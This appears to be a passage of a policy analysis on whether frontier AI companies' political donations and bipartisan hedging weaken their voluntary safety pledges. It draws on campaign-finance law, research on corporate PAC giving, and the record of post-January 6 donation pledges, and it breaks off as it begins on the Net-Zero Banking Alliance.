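# Electoral hedging by frontier AI companies and the credibility of their safety commitments

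## Political money, safety pledges and the question of credibility

Frontier AI companies are the firms that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. In the United States they include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Like other large American businesses, they lobby, they and their people make political donations, and their executives argue in public for and against regulation. Since 2023 most of them have also made voluntary safety commitments, which are public promises that no law required. They made some of these promises to governments, beginning with the Biden White House in July 2023. Others are in a company's own safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous AI capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

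Elections connect companies' political spending to their safety pledges. A company that made a promise to please one government may see less reason to keep it under the next, and a company with allies in both parties may have little to fear from either. The presidency changed hands in January 2025, and the president's party lost both chambers of Congress in November 2026, so there is now some evidence on whether companies keep their promises. Interpreting it requires some knowledge of how political money works and what makes a promise credible.

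### The channels of political money

Federal law has barred companies from giving their own money to candidates since 1907, and most of the channels that companies use today grew up around that ban. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) administers the rules. For the 2025–2026 election cycle the main ones, drawing on the FEC's *Contribution limits*, the FEC's *Inaugural committee reports* and the Congressional Research Service's *The State of Campaign Finance Policy* (2025), are these:

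| Channel | Whose money | Limit | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal gift | Individuals, except foreign nationals | $3,500 per candidate per election | Donors of more than $200 |
| Company PAC | The company's shareholders, managers and their families | $5,000 a year from each donor; $5,000 to each candidate per election | Donors of more than $200, and where the money goes |
| Super PAC | Individuals, companies, unions and other groups | None | Donors of more than $200, and the spending |
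| 501(c)(4) group | Individuals and companies | None | Campaign spending, but generally not the donors |
| Inaugural fund | Individuals and companies, except foreign nationals | None | Donors of $200 or more, 90 days after the ceremony |
| Lobbying | Mostly companies and trade groups | None | The client, the lobbyist and the fee |

A company PAC (political action committee) carries the company's name, but the money it gives to candidates must come from individuals. The company may pay the committee's running costs and, according to the FEC, may also control it. The FEC's *Who can and can't contribute to the SSF*, which uses the legal name "separate segregated fund" for such a committee, adds that a company may not reimburse employees for their contributions through bonuses or in any other way.

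Super PACs date from 2010, when two court rulings allowed companies to spend freely on elections, and anyone to give without limit to committees that spend independently of candidates. They now spend far more than traditional PACs give. *The Political Power of Firms*, a research survey by the economists Bombardini and Trebbi (2025), puts traditional PACs' contributions at roughly half a billion dollars in a typical cycle. Super PACs' independent spending in the 2024 cycle was $2.72 billion (FEC, 2025). Super PACs can also work more closely with candidates than the word "independent" suggests. Bombardini and Trebbi cite a 2024 FEC opinion under which canvassing scripts and leaflets do not count as coordination. That year America PAC, the super PAC of Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, canvassed voters for Donald Trump's campaign.

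Super PACs may not accept money from federal contractors, as the FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs* explains. This matters a good deal for AI because a company with a Pentagon contract cannot donate to a super PAC, but its president or investors can donate as individuals.

A group organized under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code may campaign as long as campaigning is not its primary activity. It reports its large donors to the tax authority, but the public version of the form omits their identities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *501(c)(4)s and Campaign Activity*. If the group gives to a super PAC, the super PAC's filing names the group but may not name the group's donors. Petry's *Money in Politics Roundup* (2026) finds that spending by groups with hidden funders keeps rising.

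Wealthy individuals face few real constraints even on regulated giving. A 2014 Supreme Court ruling removed the cap on a person's total giving, leaving only limits on gifts to each recipient. A party's three national committees may each take $44,300 a year from one person, and their seven special accounts (for conventions, legal costs and buildings) may each take $132,900, so one person can give a party $1,063,200 a year through these channels.

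Lobbying costs more than four billion dollars a year and is the least documented form of political spending for its size. Bombardini and Trebbi note that filings rarely show which official a lobbyist spoke to or what the lobbyist asked for. People who spend less than a fifth of their time lobbying do not have to register.

### Hedging and the kinds of giving that resemble it

Political hedging means supporting both sides of a political contest to keep influence whoever wins. A company PAC that gives to both candidates for a Senate seat in October is hedging. Several other kinds of giving look similar in the records, and people often call them all hedging.

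In access giving, a donor gives to whoever holds power or is likely to hold it, regardless of party, in order to be heard. Gifts to an inaugural fund, which pays for the parade and balls when a president takes office, are the clearest case, because the election is already over. The Campaign Legal Center's *The Impact of Big Money and Secret Spending on Trump’s Second Inauguration* calls them "a sure bet". George W. Bush capped such gifts at $250,000 and Barack Obama, in 2009, at $50,000, while Trump set no cap. A company that gives a million dollars to an inauguration has not hedged that election, though it may well be trying to repair relations with a side it did not expect to win.

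Some donors support one party or candidate out of preference and tend to keep giving after a defeat, which an access donor has no reason to do. Single-issue spending is harder to distinguish from hedging because its totals can look bipartisan. A group that supports any candidate who shares its view of AI regulation will back both Republicans and Democrats, but it is trying to change who wins, while a hedger is trying to make the result matter less. The AI super PACs in the 2026 midterms are hard to classify for this reason.

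Motive is also hard to infer from the amounts given. Bruce Freed, president of the Center for Political Accountability, a non-profit that presses companies to disclose their political spending, argues in the center's *Corporate Political Activity* that contributions are now "often expected or even demanded". On that view, some giving for access is closer to a required payment than to an investment. Bombardini and Trebbi add that a threat can work without any spending, because a politician who fears that a company will fund a challenger may give way. Spending records would not show this influence.

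### Whose money it is

News reports often group political donations from a company, its president, its investors and its staff under the company's name, though the four may want quite different things. The Center for Political Accountability observes that outsiders tend to read an executive's personal donation as the company's own.

Executives' personal donations sometimes seem to serve their company's interests. Bombardini and Trebbi describe a 2025 study by Teso, who found that executives' and directors' donations to a member of Congress rise by 11 per cent when the member joins a committee that matters to their firm. That is hard to explain as pure conviction. They also cite Stuckatz, who found in 2022 that 21.1 per cent of executives' donations go to candidates whom the company's PAC also supports, against 12.9 per cent for ordinary employees. Almost four-fifths of executives' donations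 therefore go to candidates the PAC does not support. But this low overlap does not prove that executives give independently of their company, since the PAC may see no need to fund a candidate to whom the chief executive has already given.

Bombardini and Trebbi count employees' gifts towards the firm's political power, which suits their purpose of measuring total influence. They even compare Musk's political spending in the 2024 election, about $288 million, with the revenues of Tesla and SpaceX. But this method misleads when used to judge a company's promises. If a company's engineers give mostly to Democrats while its president gives millions to a Republican super PAC, their combined donations look like a careful hedge, even if nobody at the company decided to make one. Each giver's donations therefore need to be counted separately, and any claim that the company stood behind a personal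 gift needs its own evidence.

### When a promise is credible

A credible commitment is a promise that others have reason to believe because breaking it would be difficult or would harm whoever made it. Sincerity alone does not make a promise credible, since the people who made it may leave or come under pressure.

An example with invented numbers shows how an election can undo a safety pledge. A company has pledged to test its models for dangerous capabilities before release, which costs it 10 a year. Under a government that threatens to regulate, breaking the pledge would cost 15, because officials would probably respond with rules the company dislikes. Under a government with no such plans, breaking it would cost 4, mostly from bad press. The company therefore keeps the pledge under the first government, saving 5, but breaks it once the threat of regulation is gone, saving 6, even though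 its technology and values haven't changed.

If the company instead has to decide before an election, and the winner will set the penalty for breaking the pledge, the expected penalty is 15p + 4(1 − p), where p is the chance that the threatening side wins. This is below 10 when p is below 6/11, or about 55 per cent. A company that expects a friendlier government may therefore drop a pledge months before the vote.

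If hedging through gifts to both parties buys enough goodwill to lower the 15 to 9, the company does better to break the pledge whichever party governs. Whether gifts buy close to that much goodwill is an empirical question.

The pledge can survive under either government only if something that does not depend on who holds office raises the penalty for a breach by more than 6. A law can do this if someone enforces it. Campaign finance is a cautionary case. The FEC needs four commissioners to issue a fine and has lacked them since 1 May 2025, so it has been unable to punish anyone, although the rules have remained in force and it has kept publishing donors' names. NOTUS's *The FEC's Investigation Backlog is Growing* (2026) counted 195 pending enforcement matters during the midterm primaries. *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that a Senate committee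 sent two nominees to the full chamber on 1 December 2026.

A contract gives a customer or partner the right to sue over a breach, regardless of the political climate in Washington. An independent tester with access to a company's models adds no penalty, but makes others more likely to notice a breach, and a company faces no consequences for a breach that nobody notices. Damage to a company's reputation can hurt its standing with customers and investors. Staff can also resign or speak out, which harms a company that competes for a small pool of researchers.

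One reason to expect many voluntary promises to lack such supports is that a promise made to keep regulators away loses much of its use to the company once the threat of regulation has passed. William Laufer, a business ethics scholar quoted by the Center for Political Accountability, describes successful self-regulation as reducing the "specter of more formal social controls". He is discussing the disclosure of political spending, but the same reasoning applies to other voluntary promises.

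### Three explanations for a dropped pledge

A company that weakens a pledge after an election may have done so for reasons unrelated to the election. There are three explanations to compare in these cases, and each affects the numbers in the example differently.

A new president or a new majority in Congress can change the consequences of breaking a safety pledge. If this explains why companies weaken their pledges, we would expect companies facing the same government to do so at about the same time, and to strengthen them again when the threat of regulation returns.

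Pressure from competitors changes the cost of keeping the pledge. If a rival skips the tests and ships sooner, the cost of testing might rise from 10 to 16, and the company would then break its pledge even under the threatening government. In that case, the timing of broken pledges should follow rivals' releases, regardless of the electoral calendar.

New evidence about the technology can change either figure. Tests may prove uninformative, or a feared capability may fail to appear. A company with such evidence should be able to publish it, and outside researchers should be able to check it. Evidence can also justify a stricter pledge, so a company that finds only reasons to relax its pledges deserves some suspicion.

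In practice, the possible reasons for weakening a safety policy are hard to separate because they coincide. On 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American systems. If an American company weakened its safety policy that spring, the election and the competition would explain the change about equally well. The company's own explanation is weak evidence, because citing rivals or new science sounds better than admitting that nobody would force it to keep the policy.

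### Who held power from 2023

The November 2026 result offers a limited test in the other direction. House Democrats will gain the power to subpoena witnesses and documents (CBS News, *Democrats retake House majority after 4 years*, 2026), so companies face more scrutiny. New federal law is much less certain. Stevenson (2026) calculates in *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?* that Democrats need four Republican senators to bring most bills to a vote, and 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives to override a veto. The House count below comes from Scripps News' *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992* (2026).

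- January 2023: Joe Biden, a Democrat, is president. Republicans take over the House of Representatives, and Democrats keep the Senate.
- January 2025: Donald Trump, a Republican, becomes president. Republicans hold both chambers.
- 3 November 2026: Democrats win both chambers, with at least 258 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, counting two independents who sit with them.
- January 2027: the new Congress takes its seats, with Trump president for two more years.

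## What research finds about companies that give to both parties

Most research on political hedging uses the records of company PACs, because a PAC has to report which candidates it funds. The findings therefore concern small, disclosed donations from large, mostly publicly traded companies. They cover super PACs and groups that don't disclose their donors much less well.

### Measuring a hedge

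Christensen, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Hedging on the Hill*, score each company on how evenly it spreads its support between the parties:

hedging score = 1 − |R − D| / (R + D)

R and D are the numbers of Republican and Democratic candidates the company's PAC funded in the six years before an election. A company scores 0 if it funds only one party and 1 if it funds equal numbers of candidates from each. A company that funds nobody also scores 0, since it has no contacts in either party to warn or help it.

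If a company gives $60,000 to Republicans and $40,000 to Democrats, its score calculated in dollars is 1 − 20,000/100,000, or 0.8. Christensen and colleagues counted candidates instead, so their score depends on how the company divides the money among them. If every gift is $5,000, the company funds 12 Republicans and 8 Democrats and again scores 0.8. If it gives each Republican $5,000 but each Democrat only $1,000, it funds 12 Republicans and 40 Democrats, and its score drops to 1 − 28/52, or 0.46. By this count, the company favors Democrats, even though they received less of its money. In practice the choice matters little, because the dollar version of the score led to similar results.

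The data cover 8,325 American companies over the ten federal elections from 1998 to 2016. At least three-quarters of the observations involved no gifts, so the average score was only 0.115. Among companies that gave, the median was 0.68, which is fairly balanced. Utilities hedged most, with an average of 0.46. Business equipment, the category that includes computers and software, had the lowest average of the twelve industry groups, at 0.06.

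### Whether hedging lowers risk

Christensen and colleagues then measured the volatility of each company's share price in the year after an election, leaving out movements shared with the market or its industry. They compared each company with itself at other elections, which removes any lasting difference between cautious and reckless firms. When a company's score rose by one standard deviation (0.27), its volatility was 0.84 percentage points lower, or about 2 per cent of the 43 per cent average. By this estimate, the invented company with a score of 0.8 would have volatility about 2.5 points lower than if it had funded as many candidates from a single party.

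The link was strongest when the parties held nearly equal numbers of seats in Congress or when policy was unusually uncertain. It weakened by more than half during gridlock, when little legislation passes and contacts in both parties have less to offer.

Companies that gave to both parties also had slightly steadier earnings in the five years after an election. Christensen and colleagues ranked companies into ten groups by the volatility of their earnings, and giving equally to both parties rather than to only one lowered a company's rank by about a third of a group. Companies that hedged also had steadier spending on research and equipment, but not on acquisitions.

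Companies that hedge politically may also take other precautions, which might explain why their share prices are less volatile. Christensen and colleagues controlled for one such precaution, the use of financial derivatives, and their results held. They also tested whether hedging reduces volatility by studying the Clean Power Plan, President Obama's limits on carbon emissions from power plants. On days between June 2014 and October 2015 when Congress discussed the plan, the share prices of energy and utility companies became more volatile than those of other companies, but less so at companies that had hedged. The researchers then repeated the test 1,000 times with randomly chosen days and companies, and the hedging effect was absent from 98 per cent of the trials.

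This is good evidence that the pattern is not due to chance, but it does not show cause. The share price of a utility that burned little coal would also have moved less on those days, and the researchers did not control for dependence on coal. They accept that they cannot fully rule out that the pattern reflects other differences between companies that choose to hedge and companies that don't. They also cite a 2019 study by Pham that found the opposite: in uncertain times, the extra return that investors expected rose less for companies loyal to one party.

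Even if hedging does reduce risk, it could do so in two ways. Contacts in both parties might give a company early news of a coming rule so that it can prepare, or they might help it soften the rule. Influence of the second kind could also lower the penalty for breaking a safety pledge, which early news would not change. Christensen and colleagues expect that companies benefit in both ways, but do not separate the two effects.

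### Which party companies favor

Meli (2024), in *Are Companies Realigning Toward the Democratic Party?*, studied more than 1,200 company PACs over the seven election cycles from 2010 to 2022. Her data include gifts to candidates, parties and leadership PACs, which politicians use to support their colleagues. Most companies divided their money fairly evenly between the two parties. More of the rest favored Republicans than Democrats, even in cycles when Democrats controlled Congress. Construction, energy and manufacturing companies were more partisan than defense, transport and professional services companies.

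In *Bipartisan Firms*, Caggiano and Rocco (2026) found the same mixture of two-party giving and a steady preference for Republicans over a longer period. They matched company data with campaign records from 1992 to 2020 and concentrated on presidential elections. As political polarization increased, companies became 2 per cent more likely to donate, and their total contributions rose by 21.8 per cent. This may mean that companies hedge more when the parties move further apart, but campaign costs also rose over much of the same period and could explain some of the increase. The increase in giving was concentrated in sectors that do little research, so it is a poor guide to AI companies.

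The Republican tilt also appears in money that companies give directly from their own funds. Federal law lets them give unlimited amounts to 527 groups, which include the two parties' national committees for electing governors, state attorneys general and state legislators. According to the Center for Political Accountability's *Corporate Political Activity Primer* (2026), companies and trade associations have given six of these groups more than $1 billion since 2010, with 62 per cent going to the Republican groups and 37.6 per cent to the Democratic ones. That split would score about 0.76 on the hedging formula. But the total cannot show how many companies hedged, because a set of loyal Republican donors and a smaller set of loyal Democratic donors could produce the same figure.

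### When a majority changes hands

The Republican victory of 1994 ended 40 years of Democratic control of the House. It gave researchers an unusually clear test of access giving, because members who had spent their whole careers in the minority now ran the committees. Cox and Magar (1999), in *How Much Is Majority Status in the U.S. Congress Worth?*, estimated that belonging to the House majority was worth about $36,000 per member in gifts from company and trade association PACs. They controlled for committee seats and voting records to separate the value of majority status from a member's own importance or friendliness to business. Moss, in a later doctoral dissertation, also found that majority members receive more from business PACs.

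Something similar happened after Democrats won Congress in 2006. Roll Call's *A Shift in Corporate PAC Giving in 2007* (2008) reported that the railroad company Union Pacific raised the Democratic share of its giving from 20 to 40 per cent. The company's spokesman denied that the new majority was the main reason. He attributed the change to a reorganization of the company's lobbying, which now focused more on the districts where it operated, many of them Democratic. Outsiders cannot easily check that explanation. Michael Malbin of the Campaign Finance Institute, a research group, told Roll Call that PAC managers had learned a lesson from earlier majorities: "We're the majority, so you're going to want to talk with us."

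However, Meli found that company giving moves towards Republicans when they hold both chambers, but returns only to an even split when Democrats hold both. Companies were no more likely to favor Democrats in 2022 than in 2010, after accounting for each company's size, home state and usual preferences. So a company that gives more to Democrats after they win may just be dropping its earlier preference for Republicans.

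### Gifts from executives, staff and investors

Executives hedge less consistently than their companies' PACs. In *Avenues of Influence* (2016), Bonica found that directors and executives give more ideologically than PACs do, back more candidates who do not yet hold office, and focus less on powerful legislators. He also found that some boards have members who support different parties.

Executives still hedge far more than ordinary donors. *Mixing Motives*, a study of executives' political donations, reports in its supplementary appendix that among chief executives of large listed companies who gave to House candidates, 20.1 per cent gave to candidates of both parties in the same election cycle, against 1 per cent of typical donors. Some of those gifts may be favors to friends in the other party, but if only donors who gave at least 30 per cent of their money to each party count as hedging,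 the figures are still 10.2 and 0.8 per cent.

Becoming an executive seems to change how people give. The researchers matched 10,584 future executives with other donors who had given in almost the same way, then followed both groups. After promotion, the share of donations that looked strategic rose by about 6 percentage points more among the executives than among their matches, and by about 20 points among those who became chief executives of large companies. The two groups may still have differed in ambition or income, but this is stronger evidence than comparing executives with the public.

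These strategic gifts add up to a modest sum. Teso's study of gifts to committee members, *Influence-Seeking in U.S. Corporate Elites' Campaign Contribution Behavior* (2025), followed 401,557 corporate leaders from 1999 to 2018. Teso estimates that they would have given members of Congress $20 million less over the whole period if they had not wanted influence. That is an average of about $50 each, although many gave nothing and others gave a great deal.

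Companies can also influence their employees' political giving. Stuckatz, in *How the Workplace Affects Employee Political Contributions* (2021), linked donations from staff and PACs at 12,737 public companies and found that, although the overlap is small, both executives and ordinary staff gave more to a politician when the PAC did. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2026) found that institutional investors in turn affect the political giving of the companies they own shares in, especially when the investors are strongly partisan or privately owned. They attribute this to the investors' own politics and doubt that it is meant to raise the companies' profits.

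### What donations buy

Researchers disagree about what companies get for their donations. Some think the money changes policy, others that it only buys access to politicians, and others that it achieves very little. In *Corporate PAC Campaign Contributions in Perspective* (2000), Milyo, Primo and Groseclose note that PAC money goes disproportionately to incumbents, members of the majority party and members of powerful committees, a pattern that fits an attempt to buy favors. But they criticize researchers for paying little attention to how much the donations matter to either donors or recipients.

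Experiments disagree on whether donations improve access to congressional officials. *Conflating Lobbying and PACs* (Furnas, LaPira and Brock, 2025) cites a randomized field experiment by Kalla and Broockman (2016), which found that contributions make it easier to see these officials. It also cites two experiments with contrary results. Records of foreign lobbying, which unlike domestic filings show whom a lobbyist contacted, add some support for a link, since these lobbyists commonly seek meetings with legislators they have donated to. Access does not guarantee votes, however, and Furnas and colleagues point to several studies in which donations did not lead to favorable legislation.

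In *Either with Us or Against Us* (2023), Selling makes a case that donations influence votes. He compared companies' donations and policy positions with votes in Congress and found that legislators side more often with companies that give mostly to their own party, even if they personally received none of the money, and less often with companies that favor the other party. If donations cause this, a company that splits its money evenly gives up the goodwill that a loyal donor earns. But companies also have good reason to fund the party that already agrees with them, so the agreement may cause the donations.

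The best evidence that donations achieve little comes from very close elections, where chance largely decides the winner. *Quid Pro Quo?* (2020), which Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch summarize for the Cato Institute, covers nearly 19,000 elections and nearly 3,000 companies over more than three decades. For races in which a company had funded only one of the candidates, it compares the company's share price after that candidate narrowly won with its share price after a narrow loss. There was almost no difference. A second test, which used betting odds to track changing expectations during Senate races, gave nearly identical results.

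This design isolates cause much better than comparing votes with donations does, but it cannot detect small benefits. Fowler and colleagues rule out an average gain of more than 0.3 per cent of a company's value from the election of one more candidate it supported. For a company worth $100 billion, 0.3 per cent is $300 million, while its PAC can give a candidate at most $5,000 per election. A donation could therefore be an excellent investment even if the test found no benefit. Fowler and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that the gain would be too small for any single employee to profit from giving to the PAC. They suggest that companies may give because nobody can tell whether it works and managers have little reason to stop.

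Their result is also compatible with the benefits that Christensen and colleagues found. A company with contacts in both parties may have little at stake in any one close race, so its share price would hardly react to the outcome. The close-election test also leaves out any company that funded both candidates in a race, the clearest form of hedging.

Lobbying makes the returns on donations harder to isolate. Furnas and colleagues found that only 3,427 organizations both lobbied and donated through a PAC between 1998 and 2018. That is 6.3 per cent of the organizations in their data, or about 7 per cent of those that did either. Most organizations evidently see no need to donate in order to lobby, but the few that did both accounted for about three-quarters of all lobbying expenditure, so for large companies the two usually go together. If such a company gets the law it wanted, its lobbying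 may have contributed more than its donations. PAC records also omit charitable gifts, political connections and the mobilization of employees, which Bombardini and Trebbi count among the ways large companies gain influence.

### Public statements and political conditions

Companies' donations follow elections closely, but their public statements seem to follow the news. In *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the U.S.*, Conway, Hall and colleagues (2026) used language models to read about 52,000 news articles and press releases on 836 companies that were in the S&P 500 share index at some point between 2008 and 2025. They identified 9,917 public positions on nine divisive issues, including climate change, abortion, race and immigration. At least 86 per cent of the positions on each issue were liberal.

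The average company took about 0.5 public positions a year until 2018, then 2.0 in 2021 and 0.7 by 2024. Companies spoke up most in months when an issue was prominent in the press or in Google searches, and the effect soon faded. Political donations rose before midterm and presidential elections, and lobbying was heaviest in the middle of a presidential term, but public positions showed no such pattern. Companies that donated more did not take noticeably more positions.

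What companies say publicly may still depend on which party governs. Conway and colleagues averaged four presidential terms, three under Democrats and one under a Republican. If companies speak up under one party and go quiet under the other, the average hides much of the difference. But the recent decline in statements counts against a simple electoral explanation, because it began under President Biden and was well under way before Trump returned to office. Republicans took control of the House in January 2023, after the peak in statements.

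Companies may distance themselves from unpopular politicians only briefly. *The Price of Political Ties* (Baldwin, Iwasaki and colleagues, 2026) finds that company PACs withdraw visible support when public attention to an issue surges and resume it once attention fades. *Principled Pragmatism* (Meli and Gawehns, 2025) describes a related compromise after the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol, when large companies' PACs cut some gifts but continued to favor party leaders and key committees. If public attention to a broken safety promise fades as quickly, bad press alone will be a weak penalty.

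### How far the findings apply to AI companies

If AI companies behave like the companies in these studies, their PACs will give to both parties, with some preference for Republicans while Republicans control Congress. After January 2027 their giving should move towards an even split, and a strong preference for Democrats would be surprising. The research gives no clear forecast for lobbying. Conway and colleagues found that it declines on average in the second half of a presidential term, but Moss found that divided government increases it.

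None of these researchers tested whether companies that hedge are more likely to break public promises, but their results make it doubtful that ordinary PAC gifts could protect a company that breaks one. In the earlier example of a testing pledge, the company would break its pledge under either government only if hedging cut the penalty by more than a third. The researchers found a fall of a few per cent in share-price volatility and no measurable gain from a supported candidate's victory. Volatility differs from a political penalty, but these findings give little reason to expect hedging to cut the penalty that much.

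Much of this evidence applies poorly to young private companies. OpenAI and Anthropic grew without publicly traded shares, so researchers could not measure their political risk in the usual way. Christensen and colleagues measure hedging over six years, and Anthropic, founded in 2021, has not existed that long. A company without a PAC scores 0 on their formula even if its president gives millions to both parties. Computer and software companies have also hedged less than most, although that could change as governments take more interest in AI. An AI company facing a single federal law that could reshape its business is more like a utility during the Clean Power Plan debate than like the average technology company of the past.

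The findings on public statements may not apply well to AI companies, whose statements on AI regulation may follow political conditions more closely than the average company's statements do. Only 3 per cent of the positions that Conway and colleagues collected supported a policy by citing the company's own interests. When an AI company comments on AI regulation, it is usually discussing rules for its own products, which is closer to lobbying than to taking a position on abortion or voting rights.

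The largest gap in the evidence is probably on very large personal gifts. Musk spent more than 50,000 times as much on the 2024 election as a PAC may give a candidate for one election. Studies of PAC gifts cannot show what a politician will do for someone who spends that much, or to avoid becoming that person's target. Such donors also often support one side heavily, so their spending may expose a company to retaliation from the other party, which is the risk that hedging is supposed to reduce.

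## Two earlier corporate pledges tested by elections

Two sets of corporate promises outside AI have already been tested by a change of political power. After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, many large companies said they would stop or pause donations to members of Congress who had voted against certifying the presidential election. From April 2021, banks joined an alliance that committed them to cutting the emissions they finance. Both sets of promises were voluntary, and there is enough of a record to show how long companies kept them.

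### What companies promised after 6 January

Hours after the attack, 147 Republicans (139 in the House and eight in the Senate) voted against certifying Joe Biden's victory. CNN (2021) surveyed the roughly 280 Fortune 500 companies whose PACs had supported these objectors. In *Can Stakeholders Mobilize Businesses for the Protection of Democracy?*, Li and DiSalvo (2022) counted 36 companies that said they would stop giving to objectors, 87 that paused all PAC donations to federal candidates, 10 that planned no change, and 147 that did not answer. Most of the companies that suspended donations would not tell CNN for how long.

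Hardly any company promised a permanent ban. CREW, a watchdog group, tracked the pledges for more than four years, and its *Corporate America has largely abandoned its post-January 6 promises on democracy* counts six permanent promises among nearly 250. One of the six came from Hewlett Packard, which said it would close its PAC but then used it to fund objectors. Verizon and Walt Disney suspended donations only for 2021. Dow suspended them for one election cycle, meaning two years for House members and up to six for senators. Home Depot said it was pausing donations to review each objector.

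Loose wording let companies reinterpret their pledges. Cigna, a health insurer, ended its support for any official who "hindered a peaceful transition of power". When it resumed giving to objectors, it argued that a vote in Congress is part of that transition. General Electric had already funded 11 objectors when it told ProPublica (2022) that its suspension "remains in place" but that its PAC would consider exceptions.

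### How many resumed, and when

The blanket pauses ended first. *Stakeholder activism can have a big influence on corporate political donations* (Li and DiSalvo, 2022) found that by the second quarter of 2021, companies that had made blanket pauses were as likely to fund objectors as companies that had promised nothing. Nearly all of the 36 companies with targeted pledges were still withholding donations from objectors that September. More of them donated to objectors in early 2022, though most funded far fewer objectors than other companies did.

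The gap was still there two years after the attack. Popular Information's *The January 6 corporate accountability index*, compiled by a newsletter from a wider set of companies, shows their conduct up to 3 February 2023:

| Promise | Gave nothing to objectors | Gave only through party or similar committees | Gave directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop giving to objectors (58 companies) | 25 (43%) | 9 (16%) | 24 (41%) |
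| Pause all PAC donations (105 companies) | 19 (18%) | 13 (12%) | 73 (70%) |

The last column treats very different companies alike. Disney gave $4,500 to three objectors, and AT&T gave $694,400 to 103.

Almost all the companies and trade groups eventually resumed giving. CREW found that 130 of 231 had done so within a year and that 65 were still holding out after two. CREW's *Corporations have given over $100 million to the Sedition Caucus* (2024), which used a slightly longer list of 249, counted 37 holdouts in August 2024, and the number fell to 15 in 2025. Popular Information's *Five years later, these 10 corporations still aren’t funding election deniers* (2026) identified only ten.

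These counts overstate the number of broken promises, because they include companies that had promised only a pause or a review. CREW accepts that some companies complied with the terms of their pledges. According to a commentary in Fortune (2022), critics were treating expired pledges as betrayals and overlooking a steep fall in business support for objectors.

Donations to objectors did fall, at least for a while. Meli and Gawehns, in *Guardians of Democracy?*, report that 38 per cent of Fortune 500 PACs announced a pause. The share of these PACs giving to at least one objector fell only from 82 per cent in the 2018 cycle to 70 per cent in the 2021–2022 cycle, but the amounts changed much more. Among 213 House Republicans, objectors received about $180,000 less from these PACs than colleagues with similar committee posts, leadership roles and voting records, a gap nearly as large as the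 $199,000 advantage of being the senior Republican on a committee. In the 2018 cycle the same people had received no less than their colleagues. One of the two researchers works for the Public Affairs Council, which has Fortune 500 companies as clients, but the donation records are public.

The median House Republican received $140,500 from Fortune 500 PACs in the 2022 cycle, up from $122,300 in the 2018 cycle. Companies could avoid objectors and still have plenty of other Republicans to fund, which made the promise easy to keep while objectors had little power.

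That changed around the time Republicans won the House in November 2022. According to Roll Call's *Amazon, other PACs resume donations to electoral objectors* (2022), nearly 20 companies and groups, including Amazon and Caterpillar, resumed donating to objectors in the last months of the campaign. Forecasters then expected a Republican majority, and several objectors stood to become committee chairs. Another 28 companies followed between January 2023 and August 2024. Mike Johnson, an objector who became Speaker in October 2023, raised $480,250 from company PACs in 2022 and more than $1.9 million in 2024. This is the kind of access giving that earlier research would predict.

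Fading public attention is a better explanation than the election for the first wave of resumed donations. More than half of the companies and groups on CREW's list had resumed giving by January 2022, while Democrats held both chambers of Congress, and the blanket pauses lapsed well over a year before the midterms.

### Employees' politics

Li and DiSalvo found that companies whose employees and Twitter followers leaned Democratic were more likely to make a targeted pledge, but no more likely to announce a blanket pause. Companies under pressure from their own people seem to have made more definite promises.

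Li's *Can Employees Shape Corporate Political Responsibility in an Era of Democratic Backsliding?* examines companies' giving whether or not they had made a pledge. It tracks the PACs of 803 listed companies quarterly from 2019 to 2022 and compares how each company's giving changed after the attack with the change at companies in the same sector whose employees had different donation histories.

A company's PAC was 36 per cent less likely to fund an objector in a given quarter when the share of its employee donors who supported Democrats was one standard deviation (23 percentage points) higher. The average probability of funding an objector was about 50 per cent. Employees who had donated to Republicans who voted to certify the election also made a difference, of about 18 per cent, so the pattern is not explained solely by Democrats refusing to fund Republicans. Li found no sign that the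 pattern weakened in 2022. It was stronger for objectors whose bills the company had lobbied on, although Li had expected companies to make exceptions for useful politicians.

Something else about a company, such as where its customers live, could shape both its staff and its donations. Li found no comparable difference in the last quarter of 2020, just before the attack, which is evidence against a pre-existing gap. The data cannot separate the influence of executives from that of ordinary staff, because the two groups tend to share the same politics. Employees also have leverage over a PAC that they lack over most corporate decisions, because their voluntary contributions help fund it.

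### Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon

Microsoft's promise was the most detailed of the four. In *Changes to political giving*, Humphries (2021) told contributors to the company's PAC that it would suspend donations to all objectors through the 2022 election cycle, and to state officials and organizations that had supported the objections. The company had first held six meetings with about 300 employees. It kept the promise, and Popular Information found no gifts to the Republican party committees either. It resumed donations after the cycle, and by August 2024 it had given $102,500 to 36 members of what CREW calls the "Sedition Caucus", which includes some newer politicians as well as the objectors.

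Google also promised to give nothing to objectors "this cycle". It made no direct donations to them, but it gave $60,000 to the party committees that help elect House and Senate Republicans. Most House Republicans were objectors. Popular Information classified the committee donations as violating the spirit of the pledge.

Meta, then called Facebook, paused all PAC donations. It was still avoiding both objectors and party committees in February 2023, long after most companies with blanket pauses had resumed donating. By August 2024 it had given $23,000 to 16 members of CREW's group.

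Amazon suspended donations to objectors without setting an end date. It said it would discuss its concerns with the objectors it had previously supported and evaluate their responses. It resumed donations in September 2022, before the election cycle ended, and told Roll Call that the suspension "was not intended to be permanent". CREW found no public information on whether the discussions took place. By August 2024, Amazon had donated $139,500 to the group CREW tracked.

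All four companies also stopped or reduced their gifts to both parties' 527 groups for the 2022 midterms and later resumed them, according to The Guardian's *Top US firms that backed Voting Rights Act donate to groups working* (2026). A Politico review quoted by Election Law Blog found that lobbyists at all four made personal donations to objectors during 2021, while the company suspensions were in force. Those donations broke no company promise, although the recipients may have seen little difference between them and company gifts. Among companies generally, Li and DiSalvo found no systematic use of employees' donations to get around the pledges.

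### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in April 2021 with backing from the UN Environment Programme. Its members pledged to align their lending and investments with net-zero emissions by 2050. At its peak it had nearly 150 banks with more than 40 per cent of global banking assets, according to Mexico Business News' *UN-Backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance Shuts Down* (2025). Each bank set its own interim targets and reported its own progress.

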